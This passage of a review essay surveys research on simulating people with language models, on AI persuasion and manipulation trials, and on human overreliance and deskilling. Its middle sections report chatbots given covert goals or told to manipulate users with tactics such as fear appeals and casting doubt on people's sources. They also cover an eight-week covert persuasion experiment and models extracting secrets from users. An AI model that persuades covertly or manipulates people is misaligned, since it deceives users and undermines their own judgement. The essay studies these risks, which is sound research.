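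The interview-based agents seem to do much better. Stanford's summary of the work by Park and colleagues puts the agents' accuracy on the General Social Survey at 85% of people's own consistency. Because people don't answer a long survey identically twice, the researchers asked participants the same questions again two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%. The adjustment for human inconsistency is fair, but the score also gives credit for answers that most people share, as the accuracy score for digital twins does. An interview about someone's life may also contain more about the general attitudes in that survey than about how the person would react to an unfamiliar situation. The agents' accuracy varied less across racial and ideological groups than that of agents made from demographic descriptions, which is better evidence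 than the overall score that the interviews added something.

### How much depends on the researcher's choices

Every simulation involves choices that a human study does not, such as which model to use and how to word the profile. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much these choices matter. He started with 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether they believe the world is just and one on their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He then simulated these people in 252 defensible ways, varying the model (nine in all), the setting for randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and whether the model saw the questions together or separately.

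Among the real people, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. The simulated estimates ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, so a researcher could have reported a moderate negative relationship, none, or a strong positive one. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 with a randomness setting of 1. Raising that setting to 1.5 changed the estimate to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00. All the simulations were poor at predicting which individuals would score higher, with correlations between −0.27 and 0.36.

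Part of this variation is chance. With 85 simulated people, a correlation fluctuates by about 0.1 from one run to the next, so the smaller differences between settings mean little. But chance alone would not normally produce a range as wide as −0.26 to 0.71, even over 252 attempts. The study covers only two questionnaires, and several of its models were small or old, so the exact range may not hold for other questionnaires or models.

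Cummins found no settings that were best overall. Settings that reproduced the spread of answers well on one questionnaire did not reliably do so on the other, and settings that matched real participants well in one respect often matched them badly in another. He recommends that researchers run many reasonable versions, publish the whole range of results, and preregister the version they will rely on. These precautions matter especially when a developer simulates people to test its own product, because at least one of 252 versions is likely to give a reassuring result.

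### Simulated users in conversation

Studies of chatbots often need a simulated user, such as the target in a manipulation study or the patient in a test of medical advice. Small errors in the simulated user's replies can accumulate over a conversation, since each reply affects what the chatbot writes next.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* scored simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled real ones. People and simulators carried out the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, with the same AI agent. The score combines how users write, how much information they give at once, how they ask for clarification, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate the conversation afterwards. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The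 widest gap was in writing style. Simulated users also tended to give all their details at the start and to be too cooperative, which helped the agent succeed more often with them than with people. They also rated the conversations too generously, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale.

Fine-tuning on real conversations makes simulated users sound much more natural. *TRACER* (2026) showed judges two conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user who had the same profile, and asked which was real. When a general-purpose model played the user, the judges chose correctly more than 98% of the time, partly because the model's writing was too tidy. When a small model trained for the role played the user, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

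*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that general-purpose models covered the user's assigned requests well but seldom sounded human. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, passed the naturalness test in 10.2% of conversations. A small fine-tuned model, UserLM-2.0, did far better and cost $0.11 per hundred usable conversations, versus $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real conversations still scored 28.2% higher than UserLM-2.0's on naturalness and 8.0% higher on coverage.

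These tests measure whether a conversation looks real, but safety researchers need to know whether it changes a simulated user as it would change a person. A simulated user could write exactly like a lonely teenager and still be easier or harder to persuade than one. To check, researchers would have to give real and simulated users the same chatbot and compare the effects, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did for survey messages.

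### Whether newer models simulate people better

The early upgrade from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 greatly improved forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), the correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts. This was a single experiment, but the gap between the two models is hard to explain by luck.

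Direct tests of later models show much smaller gains. On the customer-service tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-4o scored 71.2, GPT-5 72.4 and GPT-5.1 73.5, each with a margin of about one or two points. Among other developers' models, the more capable ones did not reliably resemble people more closely. One likely reason is that developers train chatbots to be clear, complete and polite, and real users are often none of these. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score for naturalness fits this explanation, as does the success of small models trained on real users' messages.

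It is also becoming harder to test whether newer models predict experiments better. Hewitt points out in Miller's article that newer models have more of the published studies in their training data, and that some can search the web for the results. A fair test may need an archive of experiments that have never been online. Human data does seem to help the newer models. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), which converts simulated answers into an equivalent number of real respondents, found that frontier models improved substantially when researchers showed them real answers from the same survey.

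## Persuasion and manipulation

The trial by Akbulut and colleagues consisted of nine studies, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, investment and health) and three countries. In the investment studies, each participant stated a belief as a percentage and then decided whether to bet money on it.

### One experiment from start to finish

Participants thought they were testing a new investment platform. In Britain and the United States, each divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars between two funds, the slow and stable Global Steady Fund and the risky Future Innovation Fund. The study recorded the percentage they put into a fund as their belief on a 0-to-100 scale.

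The researchers then randomly chose which fund to promote to each participant, and how. About a third of participants turned over six cards, three with arguments for the promoted fund and three with arguments against the other fund. The rest discussed the choice with one of the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers also instructed the version with only a covert goal not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

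Participants then divided the money again. Suppose a participant began with 60% in the risky fund. If the study promoted that fund, the researchers counted a strengthened belief only if the person moved at least half of the other 40% into it, for a total of 80% or more. If the study promoted the stable fund, they counted a switch when the risky share fell below 50%.

Finally, the platform locked the allocation and gave each participant an extra pound or dollar. They could keep it or stake some or all of it on their allocation in a "Historical Market Replay". The replay would supposedly double the stake if the allocation gained more than 5%, and halve it if the allocation lost more than 5%. A quiz checked that participants understood the bet. At the end, the researchers told participants that no replay had taken place.

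Both versions of the chatbot got far more people to switch funds than the cards did. Among people who had started on the other side, 35% switched after reading the cards, compared with 62% after talking to the version with only a covert goal and 65% after talking to the version told to manipulate. The share who staked money differed less, at 52% with the cards and 60% and 62% with the two chatbot versions, respectively. The stake is a loose measure of influence, because someone who ignored the chatbot's advice could still bet on their own allocation.

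### More tactics, often the same effect

How often a model uses manipulative tactics is its propensity, and how often people change is its efficacy. The paper's counts give these percentages for efficacy:

| Topic and outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
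| Policy: gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Investment: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
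| Health: gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The two versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in nine of the twelve rows. The exceptions were strengthened views on investment and both measures of belief in the health studies, where participants chose between two invented food supplements.

On health, the version with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views, and the version told to manipulate only matched them. Participants also found the health chatbot dull, and rated the covert-goal version 2.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 in the policy studies. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training made it stick closely to its instructions on health. The version told to manipulate was rated 3.2 for helpfulness, so that instruction may have helped partly by giving a repetitive chatbot more to say.

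The propensity figures (30.3% and 8.8% of responses containing a manipulative tactic) come only from the policy studies. Nobody counted tactics in the other six studies, so it is unknown how much more common they became in the three cases where the instruction to manipulate made a difference.

The count is rough. A language model checked every response for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on people's sources of information, casting doubt on their own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The model's labels matched experts' labels 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but matched ordinary raters' labels only 57.3% of the time on a set made up largely of borderline cases. Ordinary raters are a poor standard here, though, since their agreement with experts was −0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and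 0 is chance. The model's agreement with experts was 0.15. The contrast between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either number, because the same model labeled both sets of responses.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on people's sources were associated with more. No tactic was significantly associated with signing petitions or giving money.

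### Simulated participants and national differences

Akbulut and colleagues also had the model argue about policy with simulated participants. A second language model played people with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to advice. The first model used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its responses when instructed to use them and in 22.3% when given only a covert goal. Those rates are 2.1 and 2.5 times the rates with real people. The rate was 1.9% in conversations where the model only helped the simulated participant decide.

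The simulation ranked the two versions correctly but greatly overstated how often each used the tactics. The researchers attribute the higher rates in simulation to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Prompting may also explain part of the gap, since they point out that they could prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read the replies. Either way, a developer who used simulated conversations to check that a model used the tactics in fewer than, say, 10% of responses would have failed a model that passed with real people.

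The national comparisons also need care. India differed from the other two countries in nearly every test, while Britain and the United States differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the policy and health studies, participants in India were more likely than the others to give up money or agree to a further step, but less likely to strengthen their views. These tests pooled people who had read cards with people who had talked to the chatbot, so they show only that participants in India behaved differently in the experiment as a whole, perhaps because they were more willing to sign or donate no matter who asked. The tests did not measure whether the chatbot's advantage over the cards was larger or smaller in India.

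### What makes a chatbot persuasive

If an instruction to manipulate adds little, something else must explain why chatbots persuade so well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) worked with the UK AI Security Institute to look for that explanation in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models for up to ten turns, and rated it again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model and its persuasion strategy, so differences between strategies are causal, unlike the associations with fear and guilt.

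The most persuasive model as released, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. Conversation mattered: it was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model in one experiment, and 52% more in another. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several levers:

- **Size.** A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.
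- **Strategy.** Telling the model to offer facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the effect of simply telling it to be persuasive. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing (drawing out people's own experiences), did worse than the simple instruction.
- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the participant added 0.4 points.

In one kind of later training, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 human conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models and made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as an earlier GPT-4o. For the leading commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Predictions of human responses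 were therefore good enough to make a chatbot more persuasive, but the predictor was trained on data from tens of thousands of people.

The changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Across strategies, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The claims were mostly accurate, but these changes tended to lower accuracy. When GPT-4o's instructions called for facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. However, inaccuracy itself does not seem to increase persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and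 its persuasiveness did not rise.

A later study supports the idea that volume matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had practised against it.

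These results make the line between persuasion and manipulation hard to draw in practice. Offering evidence is the standard example of respectable persuasion, but participants in the debater study could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up was 0.05. A person who changes their mind after thirty claims in ten minutes, some of them false, has been given reasons but little chance to check them, and counting sentences that appeal to fear or guilt would not detect this.

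Much of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the debater study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

The institute has also studied deception, which Gausen defines as deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. In her talk she describes games in which about 16,000 people talked with a partner who might be an AI system. If the partner was an AI, participants stood to gain by keeping a secret from it. She calls the models "superhuman" at extracting the secrets. An advantage of this design over the opinion studies is that participants had a reason to resist. But outsiders cannot yet assess the result, because she gives no success rates for models or people in the talk, and the institute (AISI) had not posted about the study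 on its blog by late October 2026.

### From opinions to actions

Changing what someone says about a policy matters less if they then do nothing about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could move people to act, using 14,779 participants in Britain and real petitions on subjects such as asylum seekers' right to work. After talking to a chatbot, participants could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the campaign. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

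A persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, participants also gave the campaigning organisation an extra 4.9% of their bonus. Akbulut and colleagues found a rise of five to seven points in willingness to sign, but their control group had read one-sided arguments, which may have prompted some signatures.

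More surprisingly, the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second, and the correlations between opinion change and signatures were 0.05 and 0.18. Taken alone, these correlations are weak evidence that no link exists. A correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant with 15 conditions and about 0.7 with eight, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate link.

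Comparing the strategies gives better evidence. Arguing from facts about the issue changed opinions the most but had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques had the largest effect on signatures, at 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. A chatbot can apparently get supporters to act without changing their minds. A developer who tested only for changes of opinion would miss this, and could rank its models in the wrong order for risk.

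The debater study ended with a test of real donations. A chatbot and professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the chatbot by about 21. Four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new choice about donating and detected no effect of either.

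### Paid volunteers with little to lose

All these participants were paid volunteers recruited online, and none could lose more than a few pounds or dollars. A sceptic could argue that their responses show little about real manipulation, because they may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, had no reason to protect imaginary savings, and were being paid to keep reading.

The easiest objection to answer is that participants were only being polite. Few people give a campaign their name and email address to be polite to a researcher. Hackenburg and colleagues add that politeness would be unlikely to last for months. That argument holds for the 1.9 points that did last, but it leaves open whether the other 11 were sincere changes of mind that wore off or were never sincere.

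Akbulut and colleagues defend the low stakes by saying that inflicting real harm on participants would be indefensible. They also suggest that a small harm to each person could add up to a large one across a society. The ethical limit explains the design of these studies, but a result about one dollar may not carry over to a pension. People may check advice more carefully when their savings depend on it, but they may also be easier to influence when they are frightened or the subject is personal. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the study does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors". She says the company is exploring ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where users might be more susceptible.

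Researchers have now tested the point about paid attention, which turned out to be the most serious. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid people to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation of the usual kind at the end.

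Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, those effects would have changed support by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. The average effect on a group is the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on those people. Being in the first group raised the share who heard the chatbot's case by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations, so the average effect on the group was about 0.034 standard deviations.

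The larger reason is that the chatbot did little to persuade the people it reached, since 0.068 is less than a fifth of 0.36. It mentioned basic income only briefly, using a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version. A company could order its chatbot to argue longer and more often, but users might then notice what it was doing. Even with this restrained version, users were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

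Covert persuasion could have larger effects than the experiment found. The experiment covered one issue and relied only on instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade or, as Gausen suggests, use the rapport that a model has built with someone. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Experiments without consent avoid this problem but raise ethical ones. The result does undermine any estimate of real-world influence that is based on conversations people were paid to have and assumes that everyone will have one.

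Velez and colleagues also tried a cheaper way to forecast the outcome. They replayed each participant's conversations from the first four weeks with the persuasive instructions added, and counted how often the model would have tried to persuade them. These counts predicted exposure fairly well. The third of users with the highest counts later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest. The counts did not predict who would be persuaded, as the effect on opinions was no larger among people with higher counts.

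## Overreliance and automation bias

Researchers in the persuasion trials instructed a model to change people's minds, but a model can also mislead people without that instruction if it gives a wrong answer and they accept it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines such overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. People who distrust a system may still follow its advice to save time, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor measure of reliance.

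### Measuring reliance

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The researchers know the right answers and sometimes make some of the advice wrong on purpose. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right advice that they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used this sequence.

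Final accuracy alone can hide both errors. Suppose two groups answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI system that is right on 80 of them:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 18 | 2 |
| Right advice rejected (out of 80) | 4 | 20 |
| Overreliance | 90% | 10% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 25% |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 78% |

Both groups make 22 mistakes, but Group A accepts nearly all of the system's output and Group B is too suspicious of it. If the system became right only half the time and the groups kept their habits, Group A's accuracy would fall to 52.5% and Group B's would rise to 82.5%.

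Researchers record a person's answer before showing them the AI's, because the person may have reached the same wrong answer without help. Many recent studies therefore count only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 dermatology physicians and CORA, an assistant that cites sources for its answers. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their own answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

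Those 17 cases are only 2.3% of the study's 736 decisions, so the choice of denominator matters a lot. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists were harmed by adopting the model's errors in 0.2% of observations, or 12 of 5,264. But the model was wrong only 120 times, so the harm occurred in 10% of the cases where it could have. When a developer reports harm as a share of all decisions, the figure largely reflects the model's accuracy.

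### From cockpits to clinics

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and neglect contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, where autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews became complacent. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential explanation by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute the problem to how people divide their attention. A pilot or doctor with several things to watch spends less time checking an aid that is usually right.

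Automation bias also occurs in medicine. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise gave only partial protection.

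Language models can produce the same effect in doctors who have learned about the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

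The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed ones. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all of it came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The groups differed even though consulting the AI was voluntary and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants did so.

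The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot separate the harm caused by wrong advice from the effect of not receiving correct advice. A physician who ignored a flawed recommendation would still score lower than one who had received a helpful one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline, and incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

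Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with it did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

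### A chatbot as the first doctor

Members of the public have less medical knowledge to judge a chatbot's advice with. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

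The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
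|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

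The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with people. One reason is that people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person began with only part of the necessary information, and seven of those people added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

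The second loss came when participants decided which suggestions to believe. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists had an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants were therefore only slightly better at picking the right conditions than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random. They relied on the models too much when they kept wrong suggestions and too little when they dropped right ones.

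The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge and may respond with better follow-up questions, but Bean and colleagues point out that this could either help real users or widen the gap between the knowledge in a model and what people get from it. Another trial would be needed to find out which of these happens.

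### Whether simulated patients predicted the failure

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. One likely reason is that simulated users tend to give all their details at the start, as they did in the customer-service tests.

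The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. For choosing a course of action, a scenario that was 10 percentage points easier for simulated patients was only about 2 to 3 points easier for real people. For identifying conditions, the researchers found no relationship.

These comparisons are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios for each model. The weak relationship for the course of action may also partly reflect how uniform the simulated patients were. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did. If real accuracy ranged from 20% to 60% while simulated accuracy was either 0% or 100%, a 10-point difference in the simulation could correspond to at most 4 points among people, even if both groups found the same scenarios difficult. A simulator with more varied patients might therefore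 do better, but a developer using this one would have greatly overestimated how well people would do with the chatbot.

Exam questions were no better as a proxy for how well people did when using the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario.

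This trial measured how well people did, without trying to count the advice they accepted. In a long conversation, it is often unclear what counts as accepting advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may adopt one part of a chatbot's answer and reject another, or absorb its framing of a problem. Career or relationship advice may have no correct answer to compare it with. The researchers suggest measuring whether people achieve their goals, days or weeks later if necessary, and whether they check the chatbot's sources. Outcomes are also an imperfect measure of reliance, because good advice sometimes turns out badly.

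### Learning less and losing skills

Reliance may also cause harm later, because people who let an AI system do a task may not learn to do it themselves and may then be less able to notice its mistakes. To test this, researchers give some participants AI while they practise or study, then test everyone without help.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, one group practised 12 fraction problems with GPT-5, which already had the solutions, and a control group practised alone. Both groups then tried three more problems without AI. The GPT-5 group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

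That comparison was probably unfair. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by asking GPT-5. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI. The second experiment gives a better estimate of the effect because the researchers checked everyone's ability before the practice began. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

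People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. This doesn't establish that asking for hints protects learning, because the groups probably differed in ability or effort to begin with, even though an easy pretest showed no significant difference between them. People who had access to the AI but said they did not use it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, and the AI is very unlikely to have caused that difference.

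*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant, then took a quiz. According to Anthropic, which published the study, the engineers who used AI averaged 50% and those who didn't averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to catch errors in AI-written code. On average, the engineers who used AI did not finish significantly faster.

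Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. Some students were allowed to use AI, and supervisors watched to make sure the others did not. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later they still scored 3.9 points higher.

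The difference may come from what the AI replaced. In the fractions experiment, asking for an answer replaced practice. The undergraduates mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things, and spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Those who had it write for them submitted better essays at first but had lost that advantage a week later. But they made up only 9% of the students who used AI, perhaps seven people, and they chose to use it that way.

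A randomised trial provides better evidence. Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high school students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice, others a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and a control group neither. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. The version that gave hints avoided much of this harm. Because the students were assigned at random, the chatbot's design caused this difference, rather than differences between the students.

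All of these trials measured how well people learned something, not whether they lost a skill they already had. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. That would be a serious decline if AI caused it, but the colonoscopy study had no randomised control group, and other things, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time.

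Strong evidence is scarce in education too. In a Stanford review published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found only 52 papers that met their standard for testing cause and effect in a collection of 1,686 about AI in education. The collection includes descriptive studies and reviews as well as experiments. Of the 868 papers added between October 2025 and June 2026, 201 were randomised trials or had similar designs. A language model and then human reviewers screened these 201 and kept 32.

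A review of 52 papers suggests that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand material than when they use it to produce their work, though neither use consistently improves learning. Students often enjoyed using AI even when it did not help them learn, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of learning. The review found a few gains that lasted up to a week, but no good evidence about effects beyond that.

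### Explanations, warnings and a first answer

Explanations often make all AI advice more convincing, even though bad reasons should help people spot a bad answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations improved appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But explanations did not help people resist wrong advice, which they overrode 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, not a significant difference. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations made people less likely to stick to a right answer when the AI was wrong.

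Citations may have a similar effect. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported a wrong answer from CORA, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The researchers did not assign this support at random, and physicians who already found an answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously. The difference is large enough to justify an experiment that randomises the support.

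Warnings can also fail by making people doubt all advice equally, which turns Group A into Group B and replaces overreliance with underreliance. A better warning would appear mainly when the advice is likely to be wrong. But Raees and Papangelis report that showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. Training is a more thorough kind of warning, but the Pakistani physicians were still vulnerable to errors after 20 hours of it. Because everyone in the trial received the training, the results can't show whether it helped.

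Making people think before they accept advice has worked better, for example by requiring a first answer before showing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list such "cognitive forcing" among the methods that improved reliance, along with second opinions. The standard experiment also requires a first answer, so it may underestimate overreliance in ordinary use, where people often see the AI's answer before forming their own. A first answer is not enough to prevent overreliance, since the physicians using CORA had to give one and still abandoned 35% of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

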